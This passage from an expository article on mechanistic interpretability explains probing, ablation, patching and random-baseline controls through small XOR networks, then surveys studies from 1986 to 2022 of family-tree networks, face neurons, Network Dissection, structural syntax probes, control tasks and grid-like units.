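# Evidence that neural networks learn interpretable processes without being trained to have them

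## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the pixels of a photograph into a score for each possible label, or a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next word. How it does so depends on its weights, which are many numbers that nobody normally sets by hand. A training procedure adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are close to the right ones. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design this procedure and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

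Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the mechanisms by which neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers in the field, and some who worked long before it had a name, have reported that trained networks contain steps a person can recognise and describe, although training never specified those steps. Judging these reports requires knowing what training does specify and what each kind of test can show.

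### A network small enough to read

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1. The answer is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and otherwise 0. This network computes it:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The units h1 and h2 are called hidden units, or neurons, because they sit between the input and the output. The weights are the fixed numbers: the 1 that multiplies each input, the −1 inside h2, and the 1 and −2 in the last line. An activation is the value a unit takes on a given input, so unlike the weights, it changes from input to input.

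| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden units are necessary because without them the output could only be a weighted sum, a + b·x1 + c·x2. For any such sum, the outputs on (0,0) and (1,1) add up to 2a + b + c, and so do the outputs on (1,0) and (0,1). For exclusive-or, the first pair must add up to 0 and the second to 2. The lecture chapter *The XOR Problem* describes exclusive-or as the simplest Boolean function that a network without hidden units cannot compute.

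These weights come from the chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* that Ma (2025) summarises in *XOR Problem & ReLU Networks*. A person chose them, so the network is no evidence about learning. It is useful here because we know the correct account of it in advance and can compare each test's result with that account.

In practice, gradient descent finds the weights. It starts from random values, runs the network on examples and combines the errors into one number, the loss. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. ml4a's *How neural networks are trained* compares this to walking down a mountain by repeatedly stepping downhill.

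To work through one step of gradient descent by hand, suppose the weight from h2 to y were −1 instead of −2. On (1,1) the network would output 2 − 1 = 1 instead of the correct answer, 0, giving a squared error of 1. Increasing the weight would increase the squared error at a rate of 2, so gradient descent decreases the weight. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to −1.2, the output drops to 0.8, and the squared error drops to 0.64. The other three inputs don't affect this weight's update because h2 is 0 on all of them.

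The language models in later sections are transformers, which have more parts but use the same kind of unit. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers at each token's position. This list is called the residual stream, and it is a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, each attention head calculates how much each earlier position matters to the current one, then adds information from those positions to the current one, weighted by those amounts. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately, using a row of neurons like h1 and h2. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for each possible next token.

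### What training leaves free

Direct supervision means any label, loss term or design choice that specifies which internal step or representation the network should form. Concept-bottleneck models, which Sharkey and colleagues list among systems interpretable by design, are a clear example. Their developers train an intermediate layer to output named concepts before the model gives a final answer, so finding those concepts in that layer is not evidence that networks learn them without being trained to.

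Ordinary training scores only the network's output. When a photograph is labelled "dog", the loss compares the output with that label and does not measure whether the network detected ears or fur. In next-word prediction, the correct answer is the word that comes next in the text. After "the keys to the cabinet", a high probability for "are" gives a lower loss than a high probability for "is", whether the network tracks the grammatical subject or relies on a store of common phrases. Gradient descent also adjusts the hidden weights, but it derives every adjustment from the error at the output.

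A second network computes exclusive-or by a different process. Let g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = g1 + g2. This network also outputs 0, 1, 1, 0 on the four training examples, but it compares the inputs with each other, whereas the original network counts how many are on. The two networks differ on some other inputs, such as (0.5, 0.5), where the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. When a network is trained, the examples likewise fit more than one possible process. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) shows a ReLU network with two hidden units that learned exclusive-or by joining two opposite regions into a stripe, a solution that fails outside the range of the training data.

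Two qualifications apply throughout. A network's architecture favours some solutions over others. For example, a convolutional image network applies the same detectors everywhere in the picture, so that uniformity shouldn't count as something it learned. A language model's training text may also contain worked sums and proofs, which supervise the steps the model writes out but not the activations that produce them.

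### Three claims, and a test for each

The statement that a network "represents X" can mean that its activations carry information about X, that the network uses this information, or that it computes its answer by a particular algorithm involving X. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and needs a different test.

The weakest claim is that a network's activations carry information about some X, as in the examples from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), where smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. Researchers test this claim with a probe, a simple classifier or regression that they train to read X from the activations. In the counting network, a probe for "both inputs are on" succeeds because h2 is 1 in exactly that case. A probe for "x1 is on" can classify at most three of the four inputs correctly, because (1,0) and (0,1) produce identical activations.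 *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) describes the same effect geometrically, with two hidden units converting four input points into three that a straight line can separate. The failure of the probe for "x1 is on" also rules out any algorithm past the hidden layer that depends on which input was on.

Whether the network uses the information is a causal question, so answering it takes an intervention. Ablation removes a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average. With h2 set to zero, the outputs on (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) become 0, 1, 1 and 2. Only the last is wrong (it should be 0), so h2 matters for exactly the case that a probe would associate with it. The result depends on the replacement value. With h2 set to 0.25, its average over the four inputs, the outputs are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, all of them wrong.

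Activation patching replaces an activation on one input with its value from another. If the network runs on (1,0) but with h2 taken from (1,1), the output drops from 1 to −1. This shows that h2 affects the output, and in which direction, but the network never outputs −1 on a real input, because h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 never occur together. Patching h1 as well gives 0, the same output as for (1,1). An ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the component was unused. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, notes that another pathway sometimes compensates for the ablated component.

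Philosophers draw a similar distinction. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a version of Harding's 2023 criteria under which activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. The last condition means that patching the property's signature into an input that lacks the property should make the network err as if the property were present. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. The dispute matters little for the experiments, since a patching experiment that meets the misrepresentation condition also shows that the network uses the information.

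The strongest claim is that the network computes its answer by algorithm A, and supporting it requires reading the weights. In the counting network, both hidden units give x1 and x2 equal weight, so the output can depend only on their sum. The unit h1 computes this sum, h2 computes any excess over one, and the output is h1 minus twice h2. This account yields the four correct answers and predicts both the failure under ablation and the output of 1 on (0.5, 0.5).

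Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well. "Compare the two inputs" is behaviourally faithful to the counting network on all four input pairs but wrong about how it works, so matching outputs alone don't show that an explanation is right. In a large network nobody can read every weight, so researchers look for a circuit, a small set of units and connections that carries out one identifiable task. They then ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Most of the circuit literature calls this measure "faithfulness", and it is a measure of behaviour.

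### Why every test needs a random baseline

A hidden unit with untrained weights, h = ReLU(0.5·x1 − x2 + 0.2), has activations 0.2, 0.7, 0 and 0 on the inputs (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). A probe that receives h and the two inputs can compute exclusive-or exactly with the formula 4·h − x1 + 1.8·x2 − 0.8, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0.

Those weights are not special. Almost any unit that ReLU switches off on some of the four inputs and not on others breaks the equality that prevents a weighted sum from computing exclusive-or, and training the probe then finds how to combine the units. A probe that receives only hidden units needs three with sufficiently different activations, because their three weights and a constant give it four adjustable numbers for four required answers. Some random units are zero on every input, so a random layer usually needs a few more. Jiang and Song, in *AI of Brain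 and Cognitive Sciences* (2023), describe the general principle that random connections followed by a nonlinearity spread inputs over more dimensions, where classes that no straight line could divide become separable. Neuroscientists have considered this as a possible design for parts of the brain. Decoding exclusive-or from a hidden layer therefore does not show that the network learned it.

The same thing happens at scale. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper describes a similar test on a randomly initialised copy of BERT, a language model, using 300 film reviews. A simple probe on the untrained network's activations predicted whether a review was positive with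 better than trivial accuracy. The activations still depend on the individual words in a review, so the probe can learn which words go with praise.

Sometimes a probe succeeds on a trained network but fails on a randomized one. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, trained probes on the language model LLaMA-2-13B. The probes could read the exclusive-or of two properties with no evident connection, such as whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not", almost perfectly. A probe that detected only plain "or" would score 75%, because "or" agrees with exclusive-or in three of four cases. When Marks shuffled the weights within the model and repeated the test, both single properties remained readable, but their exclusive-or no longer beat 75%. Training therefore produced something that made the exclusive-or readable, although the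 experiment doesn't show that the model uses it. The finding also may not be general. One reader who tried a similar test on another model got above 90% on the single properties and no more than 75% on the combination.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) shows one way such combinations could become readable as a by-product. In a toy model trained to compute the "and" of many pairs of inputs, a linear readout could also recover exclusive-or, but it needed weights of up to 40/3, compared with 4 to recover a single input. A probe with the usual penalty on large weights would therefore tend to pick up the single input first.

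Interventions and weight-reading also need the comparison. Damage to almost any part of a network changes its output somewhat, so the effect of ablating a chosen unit means little until one knows the effect of ablating a random one. A researcher who searches through thousands of components, with some freedom in how to match them to algorithm A, may also find a match in a network that learned nothing. Such a coincidence is unlikely in a network with two hidden units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites circuit searches and causal analyses that returned explanations for random networks, and recommends repeating the whole analysis on randomised weights, on a network with only one block reset, or on a partly trained copy. Probes can also be checked with a control task, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels. None of these baselines rules out a second explanation that fits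 the trained network equally well.

### Two expectations about what is inside

The search for algorithms rests on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitably defined class of intelligent systems, given enough time and good explanations. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider some version of the principle necessary for the field but don't argue that it is true. The alternative is that networks rely on what they call Alien Concepts, which play a causal role in the computation but can't be translated into human terms.

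The case for optimism starts from generalisation. Exclusive-or can be extended to twenty inputs, with the answer 1 when an odd number of them are on, and the full table then has 1,048,576 rows. A network that trained on a tenth of the rows and gets the rest right cannot merely have stored the answers. It must exploit some regularity, and a regularity allows a shorter description than the table. But that description may still be too long for a person to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves remark that a zip file compresses its contents without helping anyone to understand them. They also concede that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on bags of faulty heuristics, which might take as long to list as the cases they cover.

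Sharkey and colleagues add a reason to doubt that the algorithms will look familiar. Trained networks can predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which people cannot do, so there is no human method to look for on that task. An unfamiliar algorithm may still be intelligible once somebody has found it. A successful reading of the weights shows that one network has an intelligible algorithm on one range of inputs, but a failed search could mean either that the network has no short description or that the researchers divided it into the wrong parts. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally divide into the neurons, attention heads and layers that engineers built.

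## Hidden units that came to stand for unlabelled concepts, 1986–2017

Backpropagation calculates how gradient descent should adjust each weight in a network with hidden units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) presented the procedure in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* and claimed that hidden units trained with it come to represent important features of the task, although the task never specifies what those units should do. Their best-known example is a network that learned two family trees.

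### Family relations and word classes

One family is English and the other Italian. Each has twelve people in the same arrangement, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. The trees yield 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt Jennifer". The network receives the first person and the relationship, and must switch on the output unit for every correct answer (Colin has two aunts). Each person has a separate input unit and output unit, and the coding doesn't indicate anyone's nationality, age or parents. The signal for the first person passes through six hidden units and the signal for the relationship through another six. Two further hidden layers combine the results.

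In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) examined the weights from the inputs representing 24 people to their six hidden units and found that unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. Most units other than unit 1 ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar activations.

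None of the six units representing the first person encoded that person's sex, which is probably the first thing a human would have listed. Hinton explained that each of the twelve relationship words already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the first person adds no useful information. One of the six relationship units did encode the sex of the answer. The hidden units therefore encoded what was useful for the task, even where this differed from how people usually describe each other.

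The network could have represented the 24 people without such features, because even six units that can only be on or off have 64 patterns, enough to give each person an arbitrary code. But arbitrary codes would not help with facts outside the training set, so Hinton trained the network on 100 facts and tested it on four others. He did this twice, starting from different random weights. One network got all four right and the other got three, while the shorter article with Rumelhart and Williams mentions only a success on all four. In every test case shown, the network also slightly activated the right answer's counterpart in the other family, as one would expect if the same units served both trees. Still, eight test answers are very few. Hinton had also shrunk every weight by 0.2% after each update, partly to make the weights easier to interpret. This design choice helped make the units readable,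 but it did not specify what they should encode.

In 1990 Jeffrey Elman published a similar experiment with sentences. His network was recurrent, meaning that it processed one word at a time and fed its hidden activations back in alongside the next word. Elman trained it to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", which a program generated from a vocabulary of 29 words. Again each word had its own input unit. For each word, he then averaged the activations of the 150 hidden units over all its occurrences, and he grouped the words by the similarity of these averages. Nouns separated from verbs. Among the nouns, living things separated from inanimate things and humans from animals, and the verbs divided according to whether they take a direct object.

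Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging each word's hidden activations could group words by class without any learning. Hidden activations in a recurrent network depend on the preceding words, and words of one class tend to follow the same words. Elman responded by clustering all the individual occurrences instead of the averages, and none fell in another word's branch. This only weakly answers Plate's objection, because the hidden layer receives the current word directly, and even random weights would tend to keep different words apart. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would have been a better check. Elman also replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", without further training, and "zog" took the place of "man" in the grouping. Since the network had learned nothing about "zog", this placement must have come from the preceding words, the influence Plate had pointed out.

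Sentences whose rules are completely known allow a stricter test of what such a network can learn. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained Elman's type of network on strings from a finite-state grammar, a small set of states with rules for which symbols may follow each state. The network could learn to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical strings perfectly, and its hidden activations carried information about the whole path taken through the grammar. This is evidence that the network's behaviour followed a general rule, but grouping activations does not show how the weights implement that rule.

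### Faces, cats and the contents of rooms

The earlier networks dealt with small invented worlds. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a neuron for something as specific as a face could develop from ordinary, unlabelled images. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion weights to reconstruct the frames from its own hidden activations. The loss combined reconstruction error with a penalty that favoured sparse activations, and had no term for faces.

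Le and colleagues looked for a face neuron using 37,000 labelled test images, of which 13,026 showed faces. They tried 20 thresholds for every neuron, counting an image as a face if the neuron's activation exceeded the threshold, and kept the best result.

| Detector | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Answering "no face" every time | 64.8% |
| Best neuron in the untrained network | 67.0% |
| Best neuron after training without face images | 72.5% |
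| Best of 100,000 simple image filters | 74.0% |
| Best neuron after normal training | 81.7% |

Le and colleagues chose the neuron and threshold on the same images they used to measure its accuracy, which inflates the score. The untrained network's score is inflated in the same way, so the gap of almost 15 points must come from training. The result without face images shows that the face neuron depended on faces in the training data. The famous cat-face neuron reached about 75%, against 66.0% for the best untrained one. Both are modest detectors, and even at 81.7% the face neuron misclassifies almost 6,800 of the 37,000 images. Le and colleagues did not test whether the network relied on the face neuron to reconstruct images.

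A neural network can develop units that detect things it was given no labels for. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a convolutional network trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 types of scene, such as bedrooms and streets. For each unit, they selected the 60 images that activated it most and showed crowd workers the regions responsible. The workers described the common theme in their own words and marked the images that didn't fit. In the last convolutional stage, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen detected buildings, nine detected people, and six detected lamps, with each of the six responding to a particular kind.

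Zhou and colleagues then asked why the units detected these objects and not others. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a collection of annotated scenes, and at 0.84 with how many types of scene it was the best clue to. As in the family trees, the units came to represent what was useful for the task. A separate experiment removed pieces of a photograph one at a time, always the piece that mattered least to the score, until the network no longer recognised the scene. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms. This shows that the network's answer depends on beds, but not that it depends on the bed-detecting units, because the experiment changed the photographs and not the units. Judging a unit by the 60 images that activate it most strongly may also make it seem more selective than it is, since this leaves out everything that activates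 it moderately.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers' judgement with a measurement. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they compared the places in the images where its activation was in the top 0.5% with the places where a given concept appears. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low. If the unit and the concept each cover 100 pixels, they need to share only 8, which gives a score of 8/192, or about 0.042. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. In the last convolutional layer of a scene network, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared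 with 91% of labels written by people.

The same work contains the most important control of the period, a test of whether individual units are more meaningful than random mixtures of them. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that the mixtures looked just as meaningful, which would make naming individual units arbitrary. Bau and colleagues rotated the axes of a layer with 256 units. Suppose one unit responds to lamps and another to beds. Rotating their axes by 45 degrees gives two new quantities, one proportional to the sum of the two activations and the other to their difference. The rotation is reversible, so no information is lost and the rest of the network could work exactly as before, but the sum responds to both lamps and beds. After a random rotation of all 256 axes, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit dropped by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

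So in this network, individual units were easier to interpret than arbitrary directions in the layer, and the information in the layer could not alone explain the difference. The remaining 20% indicates how many concepts the method matches with arbitrary directions in the same trained layer. Networks trained from different random weights developed similar numbers of detectors, so the result is unlikely to be due to a lucky run. The training task mattered again. A network that learned to colour in black-and-white photographs developed almost no colour detectors, as its input contained no colour.

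### Quotation marks and sentiment

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or in the source code of the Linux kernel. LSTMs are recurrent networks whose memory cells have learned gates that control what is stored, erased and output. When the researchers coloured the text by a cell's activation, they found one cell whose activation started high on each line and decayed until the line break, others that switched on inside quotation marks or comments, and one whose activation grew with the indentation of the code.

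During training, errors could adjust the weights only through the previous 100 characters, yet the quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that it developed on short quotations and then generalised to longer ones. Their best network also predicted both texts better than a model based on counts of what follows each run of 20 characters, and its advantage was clearest on characters that require a longer memory. These results make it likely that the network tracks quotations by some general process. They don't show that it relies on this particular cell to do so, because nobody tested the network with the cell switched off. Karpathy and colleagues also presented such cells as selected examples and didn't count them.

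Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict text one byte at a time, with no labels for whether a passage was favourable. A single unit nevertheless tracked sentiment, and the network's learned representation as a whole set a new record on a standard sentiment test. Fixing the unit at a positive value while the network generated text made the text positive, and a negative value made it negative.

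This is evidence of causal influence, but it has the same limit as patching h2 alone in the exclusive-or network, because the fixed value may create a state that never occurs on real text. Other units may also carry sentiment, and the experiment does not show how the network computes the unit's activation from the words of a review.

### Readable units and the rest of the network

Interpretable units are not necessarily important to a network's performance. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training, the network had far fewer interpretable units, but its accuracy was 50.5%, compared with about 50% before. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes of the network's representations. For recurrent networks, *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks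 process hierarchical structure* (2017) argues that inspecting single cells rarely supports definite or quantitative conclusions, and becomes less useful as networks grow. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) notes that most recurrent units have no clear interpretation, and cites work suggesting that the interpretable ones matter no more to performance than the rest. It instead analyses the whole hidden state at once.

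Reading an algorithm from the weights was possible only on a very small scale. The 1986 article by Rumelhart and colleagues contains an example that gets less attention than the family trees. A network with six inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units learned to detect whether the input is symmetrical about its middle. After rounding and rescaling, the first hidden unit's weights give the sum

4·(x1 − x6) − (x2 − x5) + 2·(x3 − x4).

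Each difference is −1, 0 or 1, so the last two terms add up to at most 3 in size and can't cancel the 4. In the same way, the 1 can't cancel the 2. The sum is therefore 0 only when all three differences are 0, which means the input is symmetrical. The second hidden unit has the same weights with opposite signs, so any asymmetry switches on one of the two units, and either one suppresses the output. With only two inputs, this would be the comparing network for exclusive-or with its answer reversed.

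Gradient descent found this solution from random weights, and the explanation accounts for all 64 possible inputs. The network was trained on all 64, so the experiment could not test generalisation, but the weights still show how the network computes its answer. None of the studies of larger networks described here gave this kind of explanation for the units they named. Comparable attempts for image classifiers began in 2020, with work on the curve-detecting neurons of the network InceptionV1.

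## Grammar and spatial maps, and the controls that tested them, 2018–2022

From 2018, researchers began to look inside networks for structures that other sciences had already described. Linguists draw the grammar of a sentence as a tree, and neuroscientists had recorded brain cells in rats that fire at regularly spaced places as the animal moves around. Researchers soon reported finding both structures in networks that had never been given a parse tree or a brain recording. Other experiments then tested how much of each result came from the network's training and how much came from the probe or the experimenter's choices.

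### Parse trees in the geometry of activations

A dependency parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "Keys in drawers rust", "keys" depends on the verb "rust", "in" depends on "keys", and "drawers" depends on "in". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Keys" is 1 link from "rust", and "drawers" is 3 links from "rust" even though the two words are adjacent in the sentence.

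Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether these distances exist in the activations of ELMo and BERT, two English language models that learned by predicting words from their context. Their structural probe is a matrix B that converts each word's list of activations, h, into another list. The squared distance between two converted words is

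d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j)).

The squared distance is calculated by subtracting one list from the other, multiplying the difference by B, and adding up the squares of the resulting numbers. Gradient descent adjusts B to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances in sentences that people have parsed. The language model's weights stay fixed, and the same B is used for every sentence.

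Suppose a model has these activations for the four words:

| Word | Activations |
|---|---|
| keys | 1, 0, 0, 3 |
| in | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| drawers | 1, 1, 1, 3 |
| rust | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The fourth number marks nouns and has nothing to do with the tree. Without B, the squared distance between "keys" and "rust" is 1 + 9 = 10, while the squared distance between "in" and "rust" is only 2. To turn distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning choose the links that join all the words with the smallest total distance. Here that gives two wrong links, "in"–"rust" and "keys"–"drawers", and one correct link. If B deletes the fourth number, the squared distance from "keys" to "rust" becomes 1 and from "drawers" to "rust" becomes 3. All six squared distances then match the tree, and the method recovers its three links.

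The example works because each link is at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared lengths add up. Ordinary distances could not fit a word with three dependents, because each pair of dependents would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of it. Hewitt and Manning chose squared distances for the practical reason that they consistently gave better results.

The main score is the percentage of links the probe gets right, ignoring their direction:

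| Source of the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors without any context | 26.8% |
| Joining each word to the next | 48.9% |
| Averages of the word vectors, with nearby words counting more | 51.7% |
| The word vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained recurrent layer is the most informative baseline. It has as many units as ELMo's first layer and starts from the same word vectors, so ELMo's lead of 17 points must come from training that layer. A second probe predicted each word's depth in the tree, which also gives the direction of the links. It identified the top word of the sentence 64.4% of the time with the untrained layer and 90.1% of the time with layer 16 of BERT-large.

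Hewitt and Manning developed their hypothesis on ELMo and applied it unchanged to BERT, which has a different architecture. They also found that B needs to output only 64 to 128 numbers, although each word has 768 or 1,024 activations. The tree therefore takes up a fairly small part of the space, as one would expect if the model also stores everything else about the words.

Learning grammar can help a network predict words. Hewitt gives an example in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, his introduction to the method. The sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food" contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has run out. A model that links "was" to "chef" can better predict that the chef will stock up and return to the restaurant. In 2020, Manning and colleagues concluded more broadly in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*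 that networks trained only to predict words learn much of the sentence structure linguists describe.

### Whether the probe learned the task itself

The matrix B can contain over a million adjustable numbers and learns from trees that people drew, so it might learn some grammar of its own. Hewitt acknowledges a version of this limit when he writes that a probe can only show whether a model encodes a property in a form the probe can extract. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe, given enough examples, could learn any task from any activations that preserve the sentence.

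Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns for itself. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They assign each distinct word one of 45 tags at random, so "rust" might become a preposition and "keys" an adverb, and each word keeps its tag in every sentence. Then they train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags, and test it on other sentences.

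The language model cannot have learned tags invented after its training, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. It could memorise the real tags too. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which applies the control to part-of-speech probes in African languages, gives the example of a probe that learns to answer "verb" for "walk", whatever the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

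For predicting which word each word depends on, the control gives every distinct word one of three random rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. These are the results for ELMo's first layer:

| Task and probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
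| Part of speech, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The large part-of-speech probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random tags. Its score is therefore poor evidence about ELMo, although probes of this kind were at least as popular as linear ones at the time. The usual precaution was dropout, which switches off random units during training, but it lowered selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. On dependencies, the large probe was slightly better at the meaningless task than at the real one.

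The control also changes the comparison between layers. Several studies had found that probes read part of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and Hewitt and Liang got the same result, 97.2% against 96.6%. But the second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained recurrent layer. Accuracy barely separates the second layer from the untrained one, which reached 96.3%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer and the untrained layer, which helps a probe predict both real and random tags, while a probe on the second layer has to rely more on information that ELMo computed from the context.

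If control accuracy depends on how easily a probe can recognise words in the activations, low selectivity doesn't necessarily mean that the probe is too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads properties by prompting the language model. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper argues that random labels don't stop the activations from containing information that helps to predict them.

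These controls weaken the evidence from the structural probe less than the evidence from large probes. The structural probe is linear, needs few dimensions and does much worse on an untrained layer. Hewitt and Liang's dependency results don't apply to it directly, because their probes choose a partner for each word separately, while the structural probe fits the distances between all pairs of words at once.

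Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the answer to the worry that a probe has merely learned its labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two language models from 2024. Its probes use a hidden state from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching in that state will recover the right answer. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they must be using something besides position. The average margin was 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale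 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

### Removing what a probe can read

Even a selective probe may detect information that the model never uses. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's activations and measuring the effect on its word predictions. To remove part of speech, they trained a linear probe to predict it and deleted the directions in activation space that the probe relied on. They repeated this on what remained until linear probes could no longer detect part of speech. As with any ablation, the effect should be compared with that of deleting the same number of random directions.

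In the example of the keys and drawers, the fourth number distinguishes nouns from other words. Setting it to 0 for every word would erase this distinction but leave the tree intact. If the model's predictions then got worse, the model would have been using the distinction to make them.

Elazar and colleagues found that a property's high probing score does not mean that the model uses it to predict words. They also cite earlier work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. Amnesic probing deletes a property from a model's representations and measures how its predictions change. If the predictions do not get worse, the model may still use the property in a form that linear probes cannot read. If they do, the deletion may have removed other information that shared the same directions.

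The structural probe's results show that the tree is available in BERT, but not whether BERT relies on it. Hewitt gives a suggestive example in which he adds more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The subject and verb remain close in the probe's geometry, which would help a model choose between "is" and "are". But he shows only four such sentences, BERT has the correct verb form in its input, and he does not intervene on the model.

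### Grid cells in networks that track position

Researchers can also look in neural networks for structures known from the brain. Place cells, which neuroscientists found in the hippocampus of rats, fire when the animal is at particular spots. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire when the animal is at any corner of a triangular lattice covering the floor, as the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) explains. The pattern looks hexagonal because each firing spot has six nearest neighbours. Researchers associate these cells with path integration, which means working out one's position from a known starting point and one's movements since.

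In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a recurrent network of 100 units to output its x and y coordinates in an arena from the speed and direction it received at each step. They then mapped each unit's average activation across the arena. Some units were active at several spots that formed a regular lattice, although nothing in the input repeats across space. Others responded to walls. The wall units developed before the grid-like ones, roughly as the corresponding cells do in young rats.

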